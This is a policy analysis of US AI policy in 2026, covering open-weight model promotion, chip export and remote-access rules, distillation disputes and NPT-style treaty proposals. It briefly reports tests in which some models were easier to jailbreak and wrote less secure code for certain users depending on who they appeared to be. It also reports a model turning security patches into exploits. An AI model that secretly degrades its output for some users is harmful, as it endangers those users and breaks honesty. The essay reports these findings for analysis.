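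The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, would give the Commerce Department additional duties. A House hearing considered a draft on 30 June 2026, and Chilson (2026), a think-tank witness, cited it in his written testimony. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists the bill. The subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full committee, with several steps remaining before it could become law.

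Under the bill described in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the department would identify what stops people from adopting American open models and develop policies to help those models compete at home and abroad. It would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as censorship, the exposure of personal data, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on cost, capability and performance.

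As described, the bill bans nothing, so a company in Ohio or Indonesia could keep using a Chinese model after the department warned about it. But the department would look for dangers in foreign models while seeking customers for American ones, even though an open-weight model that helped someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if it came from California.

American technology companies urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" in an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About two dozen companies signed at first, including Nvidia and Meta. The list has since grown to more than 200 and includes OpenAI and Google, though not Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mistral, SAP and Siemens from Europe and Lenovo from China have also signed, so at least some signatories presumably care more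 about having cheap, adaptable models than about whether the United States leads in AI.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. The same reasoning applies to foreign models. If public examination makes an American model safer, it should do the same for a Chinese one. Many of the signatories also sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open models, so they would profit from the policy they recommend.

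The United States places few binding limits on American AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models before their release, and on 29 September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord is also voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers to publish information about their frontier models, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. In mid-September its backers were still hoping for a first hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

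### Chips and rented computing power

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the ban by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that serves Chinese customers using chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself. In November 2026 Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

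On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. A seller now needs a licence to supply these chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check who owns or controls their customers.

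The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Voice of America's Ukrainian service (2026) gives a figure of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The first figure implies about 16,000 units per chip and the second about 36,000, so they can both be right if the second counts a newer generation. Either way, a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for many ordinary purposes. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

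The rule also affects countries that are not under an embargo. Buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips, because the department considers these countries more likely than others to let chips reach forbidden destinations. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. The department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond by restricting imports or adding offenders to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans may not freely supply.

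The 2025 action plan had already urged allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell restricted countries what American companies could not. The White House suggested trade penalties for allies that made such sales. This is the closest Washington has come to asking for restraint from countries that have no frontier developer. Washington wants them to help deny computing power to China, but it does not tell them to stop developing AI.

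The November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 but which was never enforced. That rule would have sorted countries into groups with different access to American chips, so it resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of states into classes more closely than any rule now in force. The current controls are more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, except that the Commerce Department can change the American controls quickly and without other governments' consent.

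Congress wants tighter export controls. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026. In the Senate, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which would require licences for chip exports to countries of concern. Because both parties support them, the controls will probably outlast the present administration.

### Accusations of copying

Distillation means using one model's outputs to train another. A developer might send a strong model many thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The practice is common and often legitimate, as the industry letter argues. The dispute is about developers who extract abilities from a closed model without its owner's permission.

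The issue became more urgent on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, it overtook Anthropic's most advanced model on a well-known ranking for web-design code, according to The Wire China (2026). Some Americans claimed Moonshot had obtained American intellectual property through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly said the United States would investigate Chinese companies for theft and could sanction them. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the remark in an article attacking it.

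Three months later, Washington had not carried out the threat. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive distillation policy. Meanwhile, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its models and stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

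Lawmakers have proposed penalties, but mainly to protect closed models. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against extracting the technical features of closed American models (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also concerns closed models and names China and Russia as countries of concern. These proposals object to distillation as theft, not to Chinese frontier models as too dangerous to exist, so a Chinese developer could meet the objection by training an equally powerful model without the outputs of American models.

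Washington has been more cautious about restricting Chinese open models themselves. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. In July 2026 a senior White House official did not rule out executive action on "China-related concerns" about open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). By mid-October there was no general ban. A ban would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

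### Talks with Beijing

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Such a channel lets each government tell the other when a system has gone wrong, or ask whether an attack was deliberate, but it need not limit what either country builds.

Trump made clear a few days later that he had agreed to it reluctantly. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He described AI as a race with a winner and a loser, and promised that the government would never stifle it. This leaves him poorly placed to ask other countries to hold back, but also with less need to pretend that the rules are equal. He has offered other countries no bargain on AI that critics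 could hold him to, as they can hold the nuclear powers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The measures that affect other countries stood as follows.

| Measure | What it demands | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ban | China does without the most advanced American chips | In force |
| Remote-access rule | Sellers obtain licences to supply data centres that serve restricted customers on a large scale | Issued on 16 November |
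| Licences for five countries | Local buyers of advanced chips obtain American approval | Issued on 16 November |
| Sanctions over distillation | Chinese developers stop copying closed American models | A threat only, as of mid-October |
| Ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies | American officials do without it | Proposed in June 2025 |
| Incident channel and dialogue | Both governments talk to each other | Agreed in September |

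The chip measures do the most to limit what another country can build, by denying it equipment. A government that asked others to forgo frontier AI would need their consent, so their sense of fairness would matter directly. The United States can refuse China chips without its consent, but it needs help from places like Malaysia and Singapore, where officials can inspect data centres and question their owners. If those governments think the measures are unfair, they might inspect less and ask fewer questions.

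### Who alleges a double standard

In September, after the subcommittee passed Evans's bill, Global Times explicitly said the bill showed "blatant double standards" because it would promote American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper also said that the United States was trying to build an exclusive bloc in the name of openness.

Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's publishing group and was defending an industry that Beijing supports. It boasted that open-weight models, led by several Chinese ones, handled 54 per cent of the text passing through one American company's AI service on 25 August. Any warning from the Commerce Department might reduce that share. The article praised China's approach as open and inclusive without mentioning the content rules that Beijing imposes on Chinese models. Global Times is therefore a poor judge of American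 motives, but it described the bill accurately, since the unequal treatment appears in the sponsor's own summary.

Global Times objected that Washington was favouring domestic products and disparaging a competitor's, as governments often do in trade. This is still very different from the complaint that non-nuclear states make, because Global Times did not claim that Washington wants China to give up frontier AI or has failed to compensate China for a sacrifice. China can respond by continuing to publish good models at low prices.

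The Chinese government's objection to the November chip rule is more serious. On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of defining national security too broadly and of interfering in China's trade with other countries. He also said the rule broke understandings between the two governments. This resembles the charge of an unkept promise, since Trump and Xi had been maintaining a truce on trade. But Voice of America does not report which understanding Guo meant, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

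It is less clear whether governments with no frontier developer share these complaints. A complaint about AI from India or Brazil, both longtime critics of the nuclear powers, would be harder to dismiss than one from China, because neither country has a model like Kimi K3 to sell. India had a platform for such a complaint when it hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, and it could extend its old demand for non-discriminatory rules to AI with little change.

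Brazil now has a specific grievance. A Brazilian company needs an American licence to put advanced chips in a data centre in São Paulo, while an American company there can file reports instead. The US government would answer that it can more easily punish an American company than a Brazilian one for letting chips leak to China. That is a sensible reason, but the Brazilian company would still be at a disadvantage. The same is true in the four Asian countries. Of the four complaints about the nuclear treaty, this grievance most resembles the one about the exception made for India as a friend, except that here the exception favours American companies.

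So far there is little sign that the grievance has reduced cooperation with the United States. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister announced that month that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia thus seems to be helping with enforcement. It may be doing so only because it fears losing access to the chips, in which case its cooperation is little evidence of whether it thinks the rules fair. It is also too early to judge the effects of the November rule.

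### The security defence

American officials would say they treat Chinese AI differently because of who controls it, not because of its openness. When members of Congress proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that AI controlled by foreign adversaries posed a direct threat to national security and to Americans' data. John Moolenaar, a Republican, said that "hostile AI systems" had no business operating inside the government, according to MarketBeat.

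In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, points out that the developers of Chinese models are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. It cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to hijack or talk out of their safeguards. Several also wrote less secure code for some users, depending on who they appeared to be.

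These concerns are not equally strong for open-weight models. The worry about data is strong for a Chinese company's app, which sends users' questions to the company's computers, but much weaker for a downloaded model running on the user's own machines. Weak safeguards are a real problem, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. The finding about insecure code is the most worrying of the three, because a programmer might use the code for years without noticing a flaw. It gives a government reason to care where a model comes from, even if the weights are public. That reason would be stronger if the government also tested American models for the same behaviour and published those results.

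The institute's own proposal comes close to such a common test. It would let American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The proposal covers only American companies, but an evaluator could apply the same checks to a Chinese model.

The security argument is stronger for chips. China could use a large cluster of advanced chips for military purposes or to train models that write cyberattacks, and the exemption for recommendation systems suggests that the department tried to spare some commercial uses. But Americans who support the controls seldom talk about security alone. Moolenaar praised the November rule for keeping chips out of the wrong hands and for protecting America's lead in the race for superintelligence. Evans calls AI leadership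 "a race America cannot afford to lose".

The timing of the rule points to other motives too. The administration issued it on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The same report describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after accusations that it had ignored smuggling. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to the scandal over Huang. There may also be a real security problem. But if Washington later asked other governments for restraint on grounds of common safety, they would remember that it had talked about safety and winning at the same time.

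### China's interest in openness

On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He had good commercial and diplomatic reasons to endorse open models. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese developers the global default for open-weight AI, since programmers who want a model they can modify increasingly start with DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. The institute attributes this largely to price. Many companies can run the same published model, and competition among them pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

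China has gained influence by giving AI models away, and the United States is now trying to catch up, which makes the comparison with the nuclear treaty awkward. Countries without a frontier developer can use offers from one to bargain with the other. As long as both keep releasing open-weight models, neither can easily persuade those countries to do without a given capability, because the other might supply it.

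China has also built an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 states founded in July 2026. Beijing had proposed it a year earlier as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. Unlike the treaty banning nuclear weapons, it has a sponsor that has the technology it covers, and it could offer its members models, training and perhaps computing power.

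It is too early to count the organisation as a loss of legitimacy for the United States. A government could join to get Chinese technology without having any view on whether the United States is fair, and could keep buying American chips.

Beijing may not remain committed to openness. In the speech that praised open source, Xi also warned about the speed of AI's advance, and The Wire China suggests that limits on open-weight models may now be necessary. Beijing has not announced such a policy. But as Chinese models approach the frontier, the government has more reason to worry about what foreigners, or its own citizens, might do with them. If China stopped publishing its best models but kept them available to Chinese companies, countries that had built on Qwen and DeepSeek could accuse it of a double standard.

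## How proposed AI agreements divide the duties

The United States has not asked governments in general to forgo frontier AI, but several researchers have described what such a request might involve. Under the strictest of the four proposals compared here, the United States and China would stop training larger models along with everyone else. Two others would let a small group of countries continue developing frontier AI while the rest refrained or accepted supervision. The fourth would begin with rules for the United States and China alone.

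### The same limit for everyone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt its development until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. They modelled the preamble on the NPT's. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

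The treaty's main limit is on training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Every party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is lower than what some models had already used when the treaty was drafted. The countries that train the largest models would sacrifice the most, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead.

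To enforce the limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Working at low numerical precision and half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster would therefore be unlikely to train a forbidden model by accident.

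The training limit resembles the universal halt to making nuclear weapons that India proposed in the 1960s. A common limit on training addresses the complaint about unequal rules better than anything in the NPT does. It also leaves less room for the complaint about an unkept promise, because the United States and China would have to obey it as soon as this treaty took effect, whereas Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline for disarmament.

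### What would stay unequal

Companies could keep running the models they already had. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained above the proposed limit, many of them open-weight. The closed ones would stay with their owners, and a country without a frontier developer could not train an equivalent while the halt lasted. For those models, the treaty's starting date would work rather like the NPT's 1967 cut-off. The comparison is imperfect because the owner of a model can sell access to it, and nobody sells access to a warhead. But the leading countries would have a reason to delay the treaty, since they could keep any new model they finished before it started.

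The United States and China would also run the treaty. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Together they could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, while other parties could only send them recommendations. Even the NPT requires a majority of all its parties to approve an amendment. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A laboratory in California would need the same approval, so the two powers would check each other, but Brazil would have no comparable power over either.

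Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a small council can respond quickly when the technology changes. They leave room for other members to join. These are reasonable grounds for giving the two countries seats, but not for letting them rewrite everybody's obligations. The two could also approve exceptions to the training limit for work that the treaty's technical body considered safe, such as medical technology. If American and Chinese companies received most of the exceptions, other countries would have grounds to complain of favouritism.

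The complaint about added duties would probably come first. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, the limits would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years to remain equally strict, and the threshold for an unmonitored cluster would drop from 16 chips to less than one. To slow this trend, the treaty would restrict research into better methods. If the restriction worked poorly, governments that had agreed to let inspectors into data centres might have to let them monitor much smaller machines.

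Brazil could refuse the Additional Protocol and remain in good standing under the NPT, but it could not refuse a tighter limit under this proposed AI treaty. Before leaving, it would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then pursued superintelligence, it could face military action. These terms make quiet non-cooperation harder once a state has joined, so a government that distrusted the council would have more reason not to join.

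### Leaving a few countries at the frontier

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager doubt that major powers would accept verified limits on themselves. They found no clear case in which such powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Countries gave up biological weapons when nuclear weapons already offered a better deterrent. The United States accepted limits on missile defences when the technology worked poorly, then left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once it looked more promising.

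This is a serious objection to a common training limit, but it assumes that governments would see advanced AI as a useful weapon. A government convinced that superintelligence would destroy its maker would have no reason to want it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe in that danger. Treaties about weapons that states could control offer little evidence on that question.

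Emery-Xu and colleagues examine one alternative, "NPT+", in which a small club of countries would keep the technology from spreading and agree on how its members use it, while other countries would receive economic compensation. Those excluded countries might also get access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on its owner's computers. The major powers would find NPT+ easier to accept because it protects their position and requires less intrusive inspection of what they do at home.

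The three researchers think that entrusting advanced AI to only some countries would almost unavoidably divide the world into haves and have-nots. They also warn that powerful states have incentives to supply friends, overlook their violations, and stop paying other countries to comply. An NPT+ agreement would therefore openly invite the complaint about unequal rules, and could later provoke complaints about exceptions for friends and unkept promises.

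Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the NPT's rule on nuclear exports. A country could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency confirmed that it regulated frontier AI properly. He and colleagues estimate that such chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the electronics trade would continue as before. Because the chips also go out of date quickly, a country could not escape the agreement for long by stockpiling them.

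Belfield also considers a partnership in which the United States, its allies and large Western companies would train frontier models together. The allies would include Britain, EU members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He expects the largest training facilities to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most countries or companies could pay alone. He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, and thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China.

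Belfield acknowledges that critics could say the chip agreement creates an unfair divide, as they say of the NPT, and that Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might resent losing chips. He replies that American export controls already exclude some countries, and that his agreement would give them a way to regain access. This is a good answer if the agency judges every country by the same test. If a group of American allies wrote the test and certified its own members, an excluded government would suspect that the real condition was good relations with the United States.

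He also ranks an allied project as more legitimate than one run by a single country or a company. That seems right, since several elected governments would share control. But his ranking leaves out a project open to all countries, and Indonesia's government might see little difference between an American monopoly and an allied one.

### Starting with the two leaders

In June 2026 Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the United States and China work together on open-weight models. The work could begin without a treaty, with technical experts from both countries meeting regularly to share concerns and good practice. If that went well, the two governments could agree on standards for high-risk open models and perhaps later on "red lines" for what open or closed models may do.

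The proposal's main attraction is that each country can check the other's published models without sending inspectors, because anyone can download the weights and test them. Both governments already have institutions that evaluate open models. But testing published weights happens after release, when nobody can recall the copies, and it doesn't cover models that a country keeps secret. The proposal would therefore need testing before release to prevent harm, and that would require more trust than the starting point in The Wire China article does.

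Other countries would have no duties under this plan, so they would have little to complain about at first. They would have more reason to complain if Washington and Beijing stopped their companies from publishing the strongest models but let them keep and sell closed ones. Users elsewhere would then lose a free supply of these models because of an agreement their governments had no part in. Loke and Casper suggest applying the red lines to closed models as well, which would answer much of that complaint.

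The four proposals compare as follows.

| | Superintelligence treaty | Chip agreement and allied project | NPT+ | US–China rules for open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must forgo what | All parties give up training above 10²⁴ operations and some AI research | Countries without certified regulation go without large numbers of advanced chips | Countries outside the club give up the technology | Nobody at first; later, perhaps both countries give up models beyond agreed red lines |
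| Who may continue | Nobody above the limit without an exception, though existing models stay in use | The United States and its allies | Members of the club | Everyone, subject to any later red lines |
| What is given in return | Access to monitored chips | Access to chips after certification | Economic compensation, possibly API access | Shared knowledge about risks |
| Open-weight release | No article on release; a limit on further training of existing models | Regulators could require approval before deployment | Publishing the club's technology would defeat the purpose | Shared standards for high-risk models |
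| If the leading states do not perform | The two-member council judges; parties may take protective action | Allies that make chips or equipment could withhold them | No automatic remedy | No penalty |
| Likeliest complaint | Added duty, decided by two countries | Exception for a friend | Unkept promise | Unequal rules, if only open models face limits |
| Clause that would answer it | Other parties' consent to tighter limits | One test for allies and others | Benefits with amounts and dates | The same red lines for closed models |

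### Open weights as payment

The row on open-weight release matters because publishing a model shares its benefits but also gives up control over it. The superintelligence treaty largely avoids this conflict by limiting what anyone may train. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already published. They would instead ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new ones, to prevent large improvements.

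The treaty has no article on whether a company could publish an old closed model that it had trained above the limit. Publication would give other countries some of what the leaders had kept and reduce the inequality that the starting date creates. It would also let people modify the model on small unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues thought the models available in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Newer models are considerably stronger, so negotiators would have to decide whether to allow publication before the treaty took effect.

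Under NPT+, the conflict is much sharper. A club cannot keep a dangerous capability to itself if one of its members publishes a model that has it. API access avoids this because the owner keeps control of the model. But the owner could cut off a whole country over a trade dispute, or raise the price once that country has given up its own programme. Published weights would be a more dependable benefit because the owner can't take them back.

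An agreement could have the club publish models below an agreed level of risk and provide supervised access to those above it, with an independent body deciding which models belonged in each group. Excluded countries could keep the published models, though these would lose value as newer ones surpassed them. They would still depend on the club for the most valuable systems, so the agreement itself would need to set the terms of access.

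The other benefits are also easy to withdraw. Members of the superintelligence treaty could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while non-members would normally be refused. This benefit is immediate, unlike a promise to negotiate later. But the treaty also allows devices that would let the council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. Developing countries might reasonably ask for an equivalent safeguard against American or Chinese abuse of that power.

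Belfield's proposed agency would carry out inspections and also promote research, access and the sharing of benefits, a double role similar to the IAEA's. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that formal guarantees to share benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a technological race, but their outline of NPT+ sets no amount or timetable for compensation. Excluded countries could therefore end up with promises as open-ended as most of those the non-nuclear states accepted in 1995.

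### When a leader breaks the rules

The row on what happens if the leading states fail to perform shows the largest gap between what the proposals demand of weaker countries and how they can hold the strongest to account. Under the superintelligence treaty, any party could accuse another of a violation. The accused would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, and nothing in the treaty bars a member from judging its own case, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also block a surprise inspection, since that requires consensus too.

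The treaty's second remedy would let a party take "protective actions" without the council's prior approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, normally after sanctions and other measures had failed. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. Brazil would formally have this right against the United States but could hardly use it. China could, and the fear of Chinese action might help to keep the United States compliant, at the risk of a war between nuclear powers.

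Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the rivalry between the United States and China. Each country would have inspectors in the other's facilities, access to everything the technical body learned, and a strong motive to expose cheating. This is an improvement on Article VI, which no inspector enforces. But it would fail if both countries wanted to relax the limits at the same time, because they could do so legally and nobody else could stop them. The five nuclear-weapon states did something similar with their disarmament commitments in 2026.

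Belfield's chip agreement contains a possible check on the United States, since American companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan and manufacturing machines from the Netherlands. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could withhold supplies if Washington ignored the safeguards, but they are unlikely to do so because they depend on American protection. NPT+ provides an even weaker check, because the club's members enforce the rules. If they stopped paying compensation, excluded countries could restart their own programmes, but this would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

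A better clause would require the leading states to meet their obligations before other countries took on theirs. They could put money into a fund, or guarantee a fixed amount of monitored computing power for an agreed number of years. Brazil would then have less to lose if the United States changed its mind, though it would still have no veto over American policy.

### Promises by the companies

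In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported that month.

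The first step binds leading developers before anyone else and places no obligations on countries without frontier companies, which makes it a good answer to the complaint that the strong demand restraint only from the weak. But it requires the companies to let outsiders monitor them, which is a smaller sacrifice than training less capable models. Slowing down depends on the other two steps, which need the cooperation of competitors and governments.

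Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could also drop them if a rival pulled ahead. Other countries could then fairly complain that it had broken its promise, particularly if it was asking governments to restrain foreign developers. Publishing the evaluators' findings would help outsiders see whether a company was keeping its commitments, but only a law or a binding agreement could make it continue.

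## Whether promoting open models would draw the same charge

Publishing open models would not by itself expose the United States to a double-standard charge. The charge would depend on what Washington asked other countries to give up, and on whether it gave up the same thing. Three possible policies cover most of the range:

- a common limit, under which every country, including the United States, stops training models above some level of capability, and American companies publish models below it
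- an American-only frontier, under which American companies publish weaker models and keep training stronger ones, while Washington asks other countries not to
- unlimited release, under which American companies publish even their strongest models, while Washington asks other countries not to build their own

Washington has adopted none of these. It promotes open models but has not asked governments in general to forgo frontier AI.

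### A benefit to share or a danger to spread

Openly released models can look like the peaceful nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) suggests a "grand bargain" for AI in which caps on computing power and export controls would come with transparency and a plan for sharing the benefits. Publishing model weights would be an easy way to share some of those benefits. A July 2026 column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, says that China already treats its models like nuclear energy, as a fairly safe technology to share and sell to win friends, while the United States treats frontier models more like nuclear weapons. The columnist adds that free Chinese models also undercut American companies, so Beijing may not be acting out of generosity.

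Releasing a model openly can also spread an ability that other countries have agreed to do without. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but no comparable line separates harmless AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

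Both descriptions can fit the same gift, and both fit the Canadian reactor that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Which of them fit a published model depends on what people can do with it after modifying it, so any limit on release would have to take modification into account.

In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, Ahmad (2026) asks whether the global south will own AI or rent it. A country that downloads a model comes closer to owning it than one that pays for access, though it still needs chips to run the model.

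### Countries that refuse to join

Nuclear exporters could refuse to supply states outside the treaty, and the 2008 waiver for India caused resentment partly because it gave one of those states the benefits of membership. Publishing a model would give its benefits to every state outside an AI agreement at once. Iran could download the model as easily as Kenya, and a licence that excluded Iran would be almost impossible to enforce.

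A country that joined might even be worse off than one that refused. It would presumably have to promise not to train the downloaded model into something stronger, while a country outside the agreement could try. Free models therefore reduce what a country loses by giving up its own frontier programme, but give it no reason to join.

To reward members, the leading states would have to offer things they can withhold, such as chips, supervised access to stronger models or help with testing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes such a plan, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which combines domestic regulation, broad sharing of AI's benefits and limits on supplying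 key inputs to countries that stay out.

### How far behind a downloading country would be

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. By the institute's estimates, the leading score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so four months are worth about 5 points:

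14.5 × 4/12 ≈ 4.8

The measured gap was larger, at 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Much of the difference comes from Epoch's generous test for whether an open model has caught up. Epoch re-estimates the uncertain scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months, which is worth about 7 points. That is much closer to the measured gap, so 8 points is the better starting figure.

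If all developers then stopped publishing weights while closed models kept improving at the same rate, the gap after *t* years would be the starting gap plus 14 to 15 times *t*.

| Time since releases stopped | Gap if it starts at 5 points | Gap if it starts at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 |
| Six months | About 12 | About 15 |
| One year | 19–20 | 22–23 |
| Two years | 33–35 | 36–38 |

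For comparison, 24 points separate the original GPT-4 of March 2023 from GPT-5. A year without releases would leave a country that relied on downloads nearly that far behind. The leading states could let this happen without breaking any rule, unless the agreement set a schedule for releases.

The starting gap also depends on who publishes open models. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K2.6, that scored 151.6, against 159.4 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8. A country with only gpt-oss-120b would have been about 19 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch had no score for Google's newer open model, Gemma 4, so the best American alternative may have been closer. Still, Chinese developers seem to be a large part of why the lag is only four months, and an agreement that stopped them from training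 might lengthen it.

Epoch AI has listed no newer estimate of the general gap, but its later tests of particular skills show longer lags. Open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in cyber, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cyber when it appeared, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch had found a lag of three months and about 7 points on the general index in October 2025, so the general gap has changed little.

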